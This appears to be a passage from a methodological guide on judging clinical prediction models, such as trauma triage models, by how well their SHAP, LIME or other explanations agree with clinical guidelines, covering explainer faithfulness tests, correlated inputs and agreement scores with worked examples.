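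It helps to give these variables one of three labels. "Left out for practical reasons" covers children's heart rates and lactate. "Not mentioned" covers variables on which the clinicians have no firm view. "Should not matter" covers variables the clinicians themselves rule out, and they should write down why. The ambulance station gets this last label because the service can redraw its districts.

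Crew judgement is harder to include in a reference, because it depends on a paramedic's training and experience. Researchers who apply the guideline sometimes leave crew judgement out. *Early Immune Alterations in Adult Patients with Trauma According to Injury Severity*, for example, describes a Korean study that enrolled patients only by the red criteria and the mechanism of injury. A reference can also leave out crew judgement if it records the omission.

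### Comparing two clinicians' versions

Many of these entries are judgements, so two clinicians should make them without seeing each other's answers. Valderrama, Gochi and colleagues (2026) classified 714 recommendations this way in *Assessing the Evidence Behind Guidelines in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, and a third person settled the disagreements.

Suppose each clinician marks 24 of 40 variables as named by the guideline and 16 as not mentioned, and they agree on 34, or 85%. Two people marking at random in those proportions would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the clinicians' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which gives (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. That is respectable, but it is more important to check whether the six disagreements affect the choice of model. If the vital-signs model ranks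 first under one clinician's version of the reference but not under the other's, the reference is too uncertain to decide between the models.

### Why a good model may disagree with the guideline

The difference between advising and predicting affects individual criteria such as pregnancy. Newgard and colleagues write that pregnancy does not necessarily make serious injury more likely. The guideline includes it because treating a mother and an unborn child together may require a trauma centre with obstetric care. A model that ignored pregnancy when predicting serious injury could be right, so the reference should give pregnancy no direction and no weight.

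Treatment can also reverse a direction. In one study of 306 civilian patients with tourniquets, 92% needed surgery within eight hours, and applying the tourniquet before hospital was associated with higher survival. A model that predicts surgery should therefore give a higher risk when a patient has a tourniquet. A model that predicts death might correctly give a lower risk to a patient with a tourniquet than to a patient with the same wound but no tourniquet. The asthma rule described earlier arose in this way. The problem is widespread because, as *The Risks of Risk Assessment* points out, most prediction models learn from records that include patients who have already received the treatment in question. For each row, the clinicians should ask whether doctors already treat patients with this sign differently. If they do, the safest entry for direction is "unreliable".

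A good predictor does not have to be a cause. For example, the guideline includes the death of another person in the same vehicle, which does not injure the patient but is a sign of how violent the crash was. So even perfect agreement with the guideline would not show that a model had identified the causes of serious injury.

Markus, Rijnbeek and Reps (2022), in *Why predicting risk can’t identify ‘risk factors’*, tested how much the variables in a model depend on the data used to develop it. They trained 457 models for nine outcomes, including stroke, heart attack and appendicitis, using seven databases from the United States, Germany and Japan. For each outcome, they varied the database and how they defined the patient group and the outcome. All the models used LASSO logistic regression, which keeps some variables and discards the rest.

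Models for the same outcome chose very different variables. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the most consistent outcome scored 0.18. Counting only the 10 or 25 most important variables raised the best score to 0.44. Depending on the outcome, only 27% to 54% of variables always raised the risk or always lowered it. Yet the models discriminated about as well in new databases as in the ones they were developed in.

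Two models can both predict correctly from the data they have, yet show opposite effects for the same drug. In an invented example of 1,000 patients, 800 have normal blood pressure and a 2% risk of stroke, 100 have untreated high blood pressure and an 8% risk, and 100 take a drug for high blood pressure and have a 6% risk. If the database does not record the diagnosis, the model compares the drug takers' 6% with an average of 2.7% for everyone else, and the drug appears to raise the risk. If the database does record it, the model compares 6% with the 8% for untreated patients, and the drug appears to lower the risk.

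Triage models are probably more stable than those of Markus and colleagues, who tested only one kind of model and gave it tens of thousands of possible diagnoses and drugs, many of them closely related. But systolic pressure and heart rate also overlap, and a model can shift weight from one to the other. So it is better to judge them together, as signs of poor circulation, than to require a particular direction and rank for each.

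### How far guidelines deserve to be a yardstick

Few guideline recommendations rest on strong trial evidence. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) examined 76 heart guidelines published from 2013 to 2024. Only 14% of the recommendations had the highest level of evidence, meaning several randomized trials or one large one, and 46% rested on expert opinion. These proportions barely changed over the period. In cardiothoracic surgery, Valderrama and colleagues found that 7% of recommendations, and only 10% of the strong ones, had the highest level of evidence. *Levels of Evidence Supporting Recommendations in Gastroenterology* found high-level evidence for 13% of graded statements.

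These figures make guidelines look weaker as a reference for prediction than they are. Trials are mainly needed to show that a treatment works, but observational studies can show that low blood pressure predicts serious injury. The triage panel had 49 studies on this. If a panel reports predictive accuracy, the reference should use it. If not, the team can weight each row by the strength of its evidence. *Comparison of diagnostic algorithms used in guidelines on nutritional anaemias in adults* has a simple scale that could be adapted, from 0 for no evidence to 4 for a systematic review. Any set of weights is partly arbitrary, so analysts should check that another reasonable set leads to the same choice of model.

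A guideline can be inaccurate even when good evidence supports each of its criteria. A review cited by Newgard and colleagues found that field triage missed 14% to 34% of seriously injured patients. A model that reproduced those decisions perfectly would miss the same patients. Chen and colleagues' model, which used variables from the guideline, had a sensitivity of 80% at a specificity of 50%, compared with 62% for the red criteria of the 2011 edition at the same specificity. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because the criteria flag only 13% of patients and crews do not use them at that specificity. Still, a model can rely on the right variables and combine them better than a checklist does. The reference should therefore be used to check which variables a model uses, and the model's predictions should be judged against patient outcomes.

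#### Age

Panels have revised the field triage guideline every five to ten years. Five of the eight criteria for mental status and vital signs were new in 2021, so a reference based on the 2011 edition would lack those five. Ambulance services can also be slow to adopt new editions. In a study of six metropolitan regions, only one had adopted the latest edition within two years, and 36% of the criteria in use were no longer in the guideline or never had been. Many panels also say little about when they will revise their advice. The heart guidelines that Gomes and colleagues assessed scored an average of 1.6 out of 7 for their updating procedures. The team should therefore record the guideline's edition and a review date in the reference, and check for a newer edition before each use.

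#### Conflicts between guidelines

Guidelines for the same decision can differ. The 2011 edition of the US guideline counted a score of 13 or less on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, as a red flag. The Taipei criteria, described in *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, require a score below 13, so a patient who scores exactly 13 meets only the US criterion. Ontario based its 2015 criteria on the US edition but left out ground-level falls in older adults, according to *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*. A model that gave weight to such falls would agree with the US guideline but not with Ontario's.

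When guidelines differ, the local one is usually the better choice, since clinicians will judge the model by it. If no guideline is the obvious choice, the team can keep only the entries on which the guidelines agree, or score the models against each guideline and see whether the top-scoring model changes.

#### Patients with several illnesses

Panels tend to write for a typical patient, but other illnesses can change what a sign means. *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* notes that beta-blockers, which many older people take for heart conditions, can mask changes in vital signs. Suppose a 74-year-old man on a beta-blocker is bleeding internally, with a heart rate of 80 and a systolic pressure of 112. He meets none of the red criteria for circulation. Discounting his normal heart rate because of the drug would be medically sound, but a model whose explanation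 ranked his medication above his heart rate could get a lower agreement score.

A systolic pressure below 90 mmHg identifies 19% of seriously injured patients overall but only 4% to 5% of older ones, which is why the guideline sets a higher limit for them. *Redefining Trauma Triage for Elderly Adults* reports new thresholds derived from 274,347 ambulance cases in Seoul. The new thresholds identified 73% of patients who went on to intensive care, compared with 54% for the existing guideline. Part of that gain may have come from flagging more patients, which would also cause more false alarms. A team can write a separate reference for older patients, or leave patients with several illnesses out of the agreement score and ask clinicians to review the model's explanations for those patients one by one.

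#### Race adjustments

A guideline can also contain a bias that the organization behind it later rejects. For years, US laboratories estimated kidney function with an equation that multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 received about 21, and US patients can begin to collect waiting time for a transplant only at 20 or below. In 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation without race. The American Thoracic Society made a similar change for lung function in 2023. The older lung equations set lower normal values for Black patients, so a damaged lung could look normal.

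A reference written before these changes would have given a model credit for using race in the same way. The team can put race under "should not matter" and record any exception with its reasons. But old records may contain kidney estimates that include the adjustment, so a model can learn it without receiving the patient's race. The team can fix this by recalculating the estimates from the original blood results.

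When a guideline is weak in several of these ways, a shorter reference may be better, with only a few well-established directions of effect and the list of variables that should not matter. For triage, it might require that predicted risk never falls when a patient stops following commands, and that changing the ambulance station barely changes the prediction. This reference would easily distinguish the two invented models, but it would not help much in choosing between two models that both rely on vital signs.

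### Asking physicians instead

If no guideline fits, a team can ask physicians to rate the variables. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) did this at a hospital in Taiwan in *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*. They used 8,464 admissions, of which 1,166 led to intensive care or death within 24 hours. Their random forest had an AUROC of 0.987, their XGBoost model 0.982 and logistic regression 0.885. XGBoost had slightly better average precision than the random forest. With the two models so close, this was a good opportunity to use physicians' views to choose between them, but the team chose by performance and compared the model with the physicians' views afterwards.

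Three specialists in children's infectious diseases, with 5, 10 and more than 20 years of experience, rated each variable on a five-point scale. The team averaged the ratings and compared the resulting order with the model's SHAP values. The physicians ranked immunodeficiency highest, followed by low oxygen saturation, solid tumours, respiratory disease and cardiovascular disease. The model's top five were pulse rate, temperature, age, diastolic pressure and cardiovascular disease.

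Three variables appeared in both the model's and the physicians' top tens: systolic pressure, cardiovascular disease and neuropsychological disease. Liu and colleagues take this overlap as support for the model's explainability. But the model used up to 41 variables, and two top tens drawn at random from 41 would share about 2.4 on average (10 × 10 / 41), so an overlap of three is hardly more than expected by chance. The paper is also inconsistent about which model was compared with the physicians' list, naming the random forest in one place and XGBoost in another.

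The disagreement about immunodeficiency is more informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors manage children with this condition so proactively that fewer of them need early intensive care. If so, the physicians were right that the condition is dangerous, and the model's low ranking of it accurately reflects the records. Rarity could also contribute, because a condition that affects few children has a low average SHAP value even if it greatly changes the predictions for those children. Liu and colleagues advise doctors to combine the model's predictions with their own judgement for these patients.

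A panel can rate exactly the variables in the model, so no one has to match them to the guideline's terms, and its knowledge is up to date. But three people's opinions are weaker evidence than a systematic review, and averaging their ratings can hide strong disagreement. Physicians also tend to think of individual patients, while average SHAP values describe all patients, so the question should specify whether they are rating a variable's importance for one patient or across all patients.

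### Staff time

The published studies report how much work was done but not how many hours it took, so any estimate needs assumptions. If a physician takes two minutes per variable, rating 41 variables takes about 80 minutes, or four hours for a panel of three. Translating a guideline takes longer. At ten minutes for each of the 32 triage criteria, two clinicians would need about 11 hours between them, and a two-hour meeting with a third to settle disagreements would add six hours of clinicians' time, for a total of around 17. An analyst would need perhaps another day or two to match the criteria to the data. A guideline without published accuracy figures would take longer, because the clinicians would have to look for the evidence themselves.

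Software can do some of the work of reading the guideline. *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models* (Chari, Acharya and colleagues, 2023) used early language models such as BERT to find passages in a diabetes guideline that put a risk model's predictions in context, and four medical experts judged the results. Today's far more capable language models could draft the whole table, but the clinicians would still need to check each threshold against the guideline and decide which variables should not matter.

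## Obtaining explanations and checking that they describe the model

An agreement score is no more reliable than the explanation it is based on, so the team should choose an explainer, run it the same way on every candidate model and test it before calculating any scores.

In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) propose five criteria for clinical explanations, based partly on a study with 30 neurosurgeons. An explainer must meet the criterion of truthfulness, their word for faithfulness, before anyone considers its plausibility. A team that picks an explainer for plausibility alone may end up with one that gives convincing reasons for wrong predictions. Jin and colleagues tested 16 common explainers that highlight the important parts of a medical scan and judged all of them unfit for clinical use, partly because they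 failed on truthfulness.

### Why explainers disagree

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) shows four explanations of a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes.

| Explainer | Inputs it stressed |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Family history score (raises risk) |
| SHAP | Glucose (raises risk); body mass index (lowers it) |
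| LIME | Glucose and body mass index (raise risk); insulin (lowers it) |
| Integrated gradients | Glucose and body mass index (raise risk); blood pressure (lowers it) |

Part of the disagreement arises because explainers measure different things, so two explanations can differ and both be correct about the model. The gradients method measures how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly, while SHAP compares the patient with an average one. Suppose a model flags everyone with a glucose level above 140, and this patient's level is 190. A tiny change in glucose would not alter the prediction, so the gradient is zero. SHAP attributes much of the prediction to glucose, because most patients are below 140.

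Rawal and colleagues point to another cause, which is that LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial patients made by altering or mixing real records. A model may behave oddly on combinations of values that never occurred in its training data, and the two explainers create different combinations.

Explainers can also differ in which output they explain. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), SHAP explained the model's score (the log-odds, for logistic regression) before it was converted to a probability, while LIME explained the probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 10% risk to 23% but a 50% risk to 73%, so the two scales can rank inputs differently across a group of patients. The study therefore compared values only when they came from the same explainer.

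### Correlated inputs

Creatinine and urea are waste products that the kidneys clear from the blood, so they usually rise together. Suppose a hospital has three models that predict the risk of kidney failure. Each takes creatinine and urea as inputs, in standard deviations above average, and gives the average patient a 10% risk. In the hospital's records, the two values always match.

A patient who is 2 standard deviations above average on both inputs gets a risk of 18% from all three models. SHAP can divide the extra 8 percentage points between the inputs in two ways. Interventional SHAP fills in the unknown input with values from other patients, chosen without regard to the known input. Conditional SHAP uses the known input to estimate the unknown one.

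| Model | Predicted risk (%) | Interventional credit (creatinine, urea) | Conditional credit (creatinine, urea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine model | 10 + 4 × creatinine | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |
| Urea model | 10 + 4 × urea | 0, 8 | 4, 4 |
| Mixed model | 10 + 2 × creatinine + 2 × urea | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

Like blood pressure in the station model, urea gets conditional credit in the creatinine model even though it doesn't affect the prediction. It gets 8 points if we learn it first, because we can infer the creatinine from it, and none if we learn it second, so its average is 4. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) has a similar example, in which the interventional version correctly gives the unused input no credit.

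If the guideline names only creatinine, the interventional version can distinguish the three models but the conditional version cannot. The difference between the models matters when urea and creatinine don't rise and fall together. Bleeding in the stomach, for instance, can raise urea while creatinine stays normal. For a patient whose urea is 2 standard deviations above average and whose creatinine is average, the three models predict 10%, 18% and 14%.

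In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose. Conditional SHAP can help a biologist find out which facts carry information about a disease. A team choosing between models instead wants to know which facts each one uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends the interventional version for finding faults in a model, because it can show whether the model depends on body mass index or on weight.

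The interventional version has a drawback, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes. It runs the model on patients who are very unlikely to exist, such as one with very high creatinine and very low urea, and can therefore give closely correlated inputs implausibly large credit. Adding up the credit for related inputs reduces this problem. In the table, creatinine and urea together receive 8 points in every row. Adding their credit is sensible if the guideline regards either one as a sign of kidney trouble, but it also hides the weakness of the urea model.

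Retraining a model can also shift importance from one input to another. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports training 50 gradient-boosted models, the family that includes XGBoost, on breast cancer records. Two measures of the size of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance differed in 48% of the comparisons between models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped places only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important. Frequent swapping therefore requires inputs that are both closely correlated and about equally useful.

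When two inputs carry much of the same information, the first tree in a boosted model uses one of them, and later trees gain little from adding the other. A random forest divides the importance more evenly between the two. This could account for some of the difference that Kamal and colleagues found between XGBoost and a random forest in trauma triage. If so, a better agreement score for one of the models might only mean that it happened to rely on the input the guideline names.

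*The Attribution Impossibility* recommends retraining a model at least 25 times and averaging the importance scores. Averaging over 25 models was not enough for the nucleus measures, which still swapped ranks 30% of the time. The average also describes the training method rather than the particular model the hospital will use. The team should explain that model and use the retrained versions to judge how much of its agreement score is due to chance.

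### Running the explainer on every candidate

To make the comparison fair, the team can fix the following steps in writing before it sees any results:

1. Choose one explainer that works on every candidate, and one output for it to explain, such as the probability.
2. Choose one set of held-out patients. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* explained all the models from each split of the data on the same 200 patients, whose predicted risk was between 45% and 55%. Such borderline patients suit a study of close decisions. A hospital would do better with a random sample, plus extra patients who meet rare criteria such as amputation.
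3. Choose one set of background patients, from whom SHAP takes the values it fills in.
4. Rerun the explainer with new background patients and random seeds, leaving the model alone.
5. Retrain each model with new random seeds and on resampled patients, leaving the explainer's settings alone.

The last two steps separate variation in the explainer from variation in the model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the two on four datasets in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. On a diabetes dataset with 392 patients, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. On a credit dataset with 45,000 people, rerunning SHAP had the larger effect. A team with few patients should therefore spend more of its computing time on retraining.

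Hwang and colleagues also found that the top input in a list can be more stable than the rest. With one type of neural network on the diabetes data, the top input stayed first in about 96% of reruns. But in 30% of comparisons between runs, the top three inputs differed by more than the researchers' benchmark for a mild random reshuffling. On the credit data, even the top input changed in 43% of comparisons. Some high-confidence predictions also had unstable explanations.

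A stable explanation can still be wrong. SHAP users sometimes condense the background patients into a few typical ones, which makes reruns agree much better. When Hwang and colleagues did this on the credit data, the top three inputs usually differed noticeably from those they got using all the training records. Using more background patients is a safer way to make reruns agree, but it is slow. One run on 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor, even with only 100 background records.

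### Explanations and clinical knowledge in two Australian hospitals

In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues compared explanations with expert knowledge using electronic medical records from two hospitals in Brisbane. The models predicted either which adults on a ward would trigger a red-flag alert for deterioration within eight hours or which children would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

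The team used coefficients to explain a logistic regression, SHAP to explain XGBoost, and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which traces an output back through a network's layers, to explain a neural network. For deterioration, the coefficients and SHAP gave the same top three features: length of stay, oxygen saturation and systolic pressure. Deep Taylor Decomposition ranked level of consciousness and oxygen flow highest. Clinicians regard all five as important, so each list looked reasonable even though they differed.

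For readmission, all three methods ranked the number of previous hospital stays first. The top five predictors for logistic regression included only one that senior health administrators had suggested, while the other two lists included at least three each. This surprised the researchers, because logistic regression is the kind of model clinicians trust most.

Each explainer was applied to a different model, so this comparison cannot show whether the models or the explainers caused the differences. A longer study, *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023), applied both SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition to the same neural network. In the first of five runs, the two explainers had the same top five inputs for deterioration, but in a different order. Four of these inputs were also in SHAP's top five for XGBoost. The order was thus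 less reliable than the set of inputs, at least in that run.

The longer study also compared the explanations with the recorded cause of each alert. Among correct predictions, the top input matched the cause 48% of the time for XGBoost with SHAP, 69% for the neural network with SHAP and 73% for the network with Deep Taylor Decomposition. Most of the gap came from length of stay, which cannot set off an alert. Excluding patients whose top input was length of stay raised the match to between 75% and 80% for all three.

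The comparison measures how well explanations match clinical events, which is useful to a doctor deciding what to treat, but it does not test whether the explanations describe the model. If XGBoost did rely on length of stay, an explanation that ranked length of stay first was correct, so the comparison does not show that XGBoost had the least faithful explanations.

Brankovic and colleagues found several causes for the discrepancies, and they call for different responses:

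- **Missing information.** The records may lack a fact that matters clinically, which is the case that the "no data" entries in the guideline reference cover.
- **Related inputs.** Respiratory rate, oxygen flow and oxygen saturation change together, so different models can pick different ones. The team can score them as a group.
- **Errors and contradictions in the records.** The team has to correct the data and retrain the models.
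- **The aim of training.** A model learns to reduce its prediction error and may pass over a clinically important relationship that does not help with this. Here a low agreement score tells the team something real about the model.
- **Different methods.** Models of different kinds may use different inputs, and explainers may then describe them differently. Using one explainer throughout removes part of this variation.

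The team discussed the clinical meaning of its results with only one specialist, so other doctors might judge some of the discrepancies differently.

### Testing faithfulness

The most common test is to remove the inputs an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's predictions or performance change. Most models need a value for every input, so removing one usually means replacing its value with another. For example, if shuffling ambulance stations among 400 patients changes the station model's classification of 90 of them, but shuffling blood pressures changes only 6, an explanation that ranks blood pressure first fails the test.

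When analysts check an explanation by altering a patient's data, the result depends on how they alter it. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows that small changes can miss an input that determines the prediction. If a model flags patients with a systolic pressure below 90, and a patient's pressure is 60, raising or lowering it by 10 does not change the prediction. Larger changes would cross the threshold but are more likely to create unrealistic patients. The paper also shows that some removal tests, with suitable settings, amount to the same calculation as LIME or SHAP, which means they will favour the method they match.

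Jin and colleagues suggest testing explainers on artificial data for which the correct explanation is known. The analysts could keep the real patient records but replace the outcome with a simple rule, such as "high risk if systolic pressure is below 90". They would then train a model, confirm that it follows the rule and check whether the explainer ranks blood pressure as the most important feature. An explainer that fails this test is unlikely to do better on the candidate models, and even one that passes may explain a more complicated model incorrectly.

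AXE, the method of Rawal and colleagues, avoids artificial patients. It tests whether the inputs named as important are enough to predict what the model did:

1. Take the few inputs that the explanation ranks highest for one patient.
2. Find the patients who are most similar on those inputs, ignoring all others.
3. Use the model's outputs for these similar patients to predict its output for the first patient.
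4. Repeat this for every patient and calculate how often the prediction is right.

For the diabetes prediction, Rawal and colleagues took each method's top four inputs and found the five patients most similar on them. The model had given the same prediction as for the original patient to all five patients found with SHAP (a score of 1.0), four with integrated gradients (0.8), three with LIME (0.6) and two with gradients (0.4). These scores cover only one prediction, so they don't show that SHAP is generally the best explainer.

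A harder test used ten models built to make LIME and SHAP give false explanations. These models based their decisions about real people on race or sex but behaved differently on the artificial records that LIME and SHAP create, so the explanations listed harmless inputs instead. AXE scored the correct explanation above the false ones for all ten models. One removal test failed to do so for three models, and another for seven.

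AXE also has weaknesses in a hospital. In the kidney example, patients with similar urea also have similar creatinine, so an explanation that wrongly identified urea as the basis of the creatinine model would get a perfect score. A removal test would catch this mistake, because changing urea alone does not change the prediction. Rare outcomes also inflate AXE scores, as they do accuracy, whatever inputs the explanation includes. The team should therefore calculate AXE separately for flagged patients and compare the explanation's score with the score for randomly chosen inputs.

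No single test covers all of these failures, so it makes sense to use both a removal test and AXE. Both should be run on every candidate because an explainer may describe one kind of model well and another badly. If the explainer passes for the vital-signs model but fails for the station model, the team can't compare the two models' agreement scores and needs another explainer.

### Whether a fixed reference hides differences between models

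Rawal and colleagues object to judging explanations by comparing them with a fixed ideal. They think a good explanation should show how the models in a Rashomon set differ. If explainers are scored by how well they match one ideal explanation, the highest score goes to an explainer that describes every model in the same way.

They illustrate this with models that add up two weighted inputs. The weights are 0.7 and 0.3 in one model and 0.5 and 0.3 in another. Common scores compare only the order of the inputs and whether each raises or lowers the output. These are the same for both models, so the scores don't distinguish them, and wouldn't distinguish a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 either.

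The objection is decisive if the team chooses the explainer that best agrees with the guideline. In the diabetes example, a guideline reference would probably list glucose and body mass index as raising the risk. LIME and integrated gradients match that reference, but SHAP gives body mass index the opposite sign. The team would therefore reject SHAP, although it had the highest AXE score of the four explainers.

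Trying several explainers also makes it easy to justify a favourite model. Suppose two models agree equally well with the guideline, and each of four explainers gives one of them a higher agreement score at random. The chance that at least one explainer gives the team's preferred model the higher score is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. The true figure would be lower because real explainers are not independent. Teams can avoid this problem by choosing the explainer in advance.

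The objection is much weaker when the explainer stays the same and the models vary, because the guideline reference is then a standard for the models and need not describe how any of them works. If a faithful explainer ranks the ambulance station first for one model and blood pressure first for the other, comparing both rankings with the same reference shows the difference. This is compatible with the view of Jin and colleagues that doctors' own annotations of important features cannot count as the true explanation, because a faithful explanation may reveal a flaw in the model or a new medical pattern.

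Two parts of the objection remain. A score based only on order still cannot distinguish weights of 0.7 and 0.3 from weights of 0.99 and 0.01, so the team should keep the sizes of the importance scores as well as their ranking. A developer who knows which explainer the hospital will use could also build a model that makes the explainer produce misleading explanations, so there is especially good reason to run AXE on models from outside suppliers.

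### Models that people can read directly

Another solution is to use a model that doesn't need a separate explainer. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Examples include short decision trees, point scores and generalized additive models, which are more flexible than the other two. A generalized additive model has a separate curve for each input and adds up the values from the curves.

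Suppose such a model starts from log-odds of −2.2, which is a risk of 10%. A systolic pressure of 80 adds 1.5 and the patient's other values add nothing, so the total is −0.7, which is a risk of 33%. A clinician can check from the whole blood pressure curve that the risk rises as pressure falls. The curve is faithful to the model because the model uses it to calculate the risk.

Correlated inputs remain a problem even in readable models. The urea model above is about as simple as a model can be, but it still fails when urea rises for a reason unrelated to the kidneys. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* notes that linear models can divide their coefficients among correlated inputs somewhat arbitrarily. One remedy is ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and tends to spread the weight more evenly.

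Many readable models may also be available. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, examined small decision trees that performed almost equally well on data about reoffending in the United States. Some inputs about previous offences had no importance in one tree and the greatest importance in another. A hospital choosing among such trees would need a criterion besides performance, and could use agreement with guidelines.

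Whether a readable model is as accurate as other kinds depends on the data. Ewald and colleagues looked for models of several kinds whose error was within 5% of the best. On the reoffending data, they found such models of every kind they tried, including small trees. On a breast cancer dataset and a car evaluation dataset, no small trees met the criterion. A team can check this for its own task by including a readable model among the candidates from the start. If that model reaches the shortlist, the team can compare it with the guideline without relying on an explainer.

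## Scoring agreement when explanations are ranked features

Once an explainer has passed its tests, the team has a list of features with importance scores for each candidate model. The guideline reference is a similar list. Several formulas can measure how closely each model's list matches the reference, and the choice of formula can change which model looks better.

### The scores and what each one ignores

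Suppose the reference for ambulance crews gives five features the weights below. The other two columns show average absolute SHAP values, in percentage points of risk. All the numbers are invented, and the reference has no ties, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Feature | Reference weight | Vital-signs model | Station model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Breathing rate | 3 | 2 | 2 |
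| Systolic pressure | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Oxygen saturation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ambulance station | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The common scores give these results:

| Score | Vital-signs model | Station model | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | 1.00 | 0.67 | Order within the top three, and everything below |
| Top-3 Jaccard | 1.00 | 0.50 | The same |
| Top-3 rank agreement | 0 | 0 | Near misses |
| Spearman correlation | 0.70 | 0 | Sizes |
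| Kendall correlation | 0.60 | 0.20 | Sizes |
| Cosine similarity | 0.84 | 0.37 | Overall scale |
| Weighted Jaccard | 0.57 | 0.25 | Which features are related |

**Top-k overlap** is the share of the k highest-ranked features that appear in both lists. Brankovic and colleagues called it "feature agreement" and used k = 5 for their Brisbane models. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. If two top-five lists share three features, the overlap is 3/5 (0.60) but the Jaccard similarity is 3/7 (0.43), so a team should state which formula it used.

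Rank agreement, which Brankovic and colleagues also used, counts only features that hold exactly the same position in both lists. The vital-signs model has the right top three features but scores zero because systolic pressure comes first and moves the other two down a place.

**Rank correlation** compares two rankings across all features. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. For the vital-signs model, the differences are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, so their squares add up to 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.70. Kendall's version is the share of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite order. For the same model, this is 8/10 − 2/10, or 0.60. Real references contain ties, which require a corrected form called tau-b.

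*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) points out that both correlations treat a swap at the bottom of the list like a swap at the top, although researchers usually care more about the top. With 30 features, the order of the 20 least important can dominate the result. *MCIR* (2026) reports both a rank correlation and a top-k score because two lists can share their leading features and still disagree about the rest. As a compromise, Hwang and colleagues used rank-biased overlap, which compares the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and gives the earlier comparisons more weight.

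**Cosine similarity** uses the sizes of the scores. It multiplies each feature's two values, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values. For the vital-signs model, this gives 47 / (√30 × √105), or 0.84. Doubling every importance score leaves the result unchanged, which helps when the two lists use different units. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) applies cosine similarity to repeated LIME explanations of the same case to measure how stable they are.

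Cosine similarity can be high when two explanations share one large value, even if they disagree about the other features. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 although they disagree about the second and third features. Comparing the sizes of scores can also be misleading when they come from different explainers. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compares only ranks and top-ten lists, because LIME reports ten features by default and tends to give each a higher score than other explainers do.

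**Weighted Jaccard** is the sum of the smaller of the two values for each feature, divided by the sum of the larger values. In the table, each list is first rescaled to add up to 100%.

**Sign agreement** is the share of top features that both lists contain with the same direction of effect. The calculations above all ignore direction, so a model that treated asthma as protective would still get full credit for relying on asthma. A team should report sign agreement alongside its chosen score. Sign agreement works poorly for features such as breathing rate, which can be dangerous when either too high or too low.

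None of these scores gives special treatment to features that the clinicians labelled "should not matter". One such forbidden feature in a list of 30 might barely lower the agreement. A simpler approach is to calculate separately what share of a model's total importance falls on forbidden features. For the station model, that share is 9/15, or 60%.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

A score of 0.70 sounds high, but its meaning depends on what a random list would score. A permutation test finds out:

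1. Calculate the agreement score for the model.
2. Shuffle the model's importance scores among the feature names and calculate the score again.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, or go through every possible order if there are few features.
4. Count the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the model did.

A random ordering of five features would match or exceed the vital-signs model's Spearman correlation of 0.70 in 14 of 120 possible orders, or 12% of the time. It would match the model's perfect top-three overlap 10% of the time. With only five features, these scores can't easily distinguish even a good model from a random one.

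The average random score also differs between formulas. It is zero for rank correlation. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a rank correlation to test how faithful SHAP is, and reports 0.63 on housing data and 0.29 on wine data against a random baseline of about zero, so both are better than chance. Overlap and Jaccard scores have baselines above zero, sometimes far above, and these can differ between candidate models.

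Passing a permutation test shows only that a model's ranking resembles the guideline more than a random ranking does, and nearly any sensible model should pass. To find out whether one candidate agrees with the guideline better than another, the team needs to know how much each one's score varies when it is retrained.

### Comparing predictions as well

Kamal and colleagues adapted MEDAL's measures from work on model compression, but the measures in Kamal and Talbert's 2025 paper compare predictions, not explanations.

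Kamal and Talbert trained neural networks for three tasks, including identifying severe injuries among 50,644 trauma patients. They compressed each network by pruning, which removes the weakest connections, or by quantization, which stores the weights with less precision. They counted how often the compressed network made the same prediction as the original. On the trauma data, the original network was 84.0% accurate and the pruned one 83.6%, yet they made different predictions for 7.6% of the test patients, or about 770 people.

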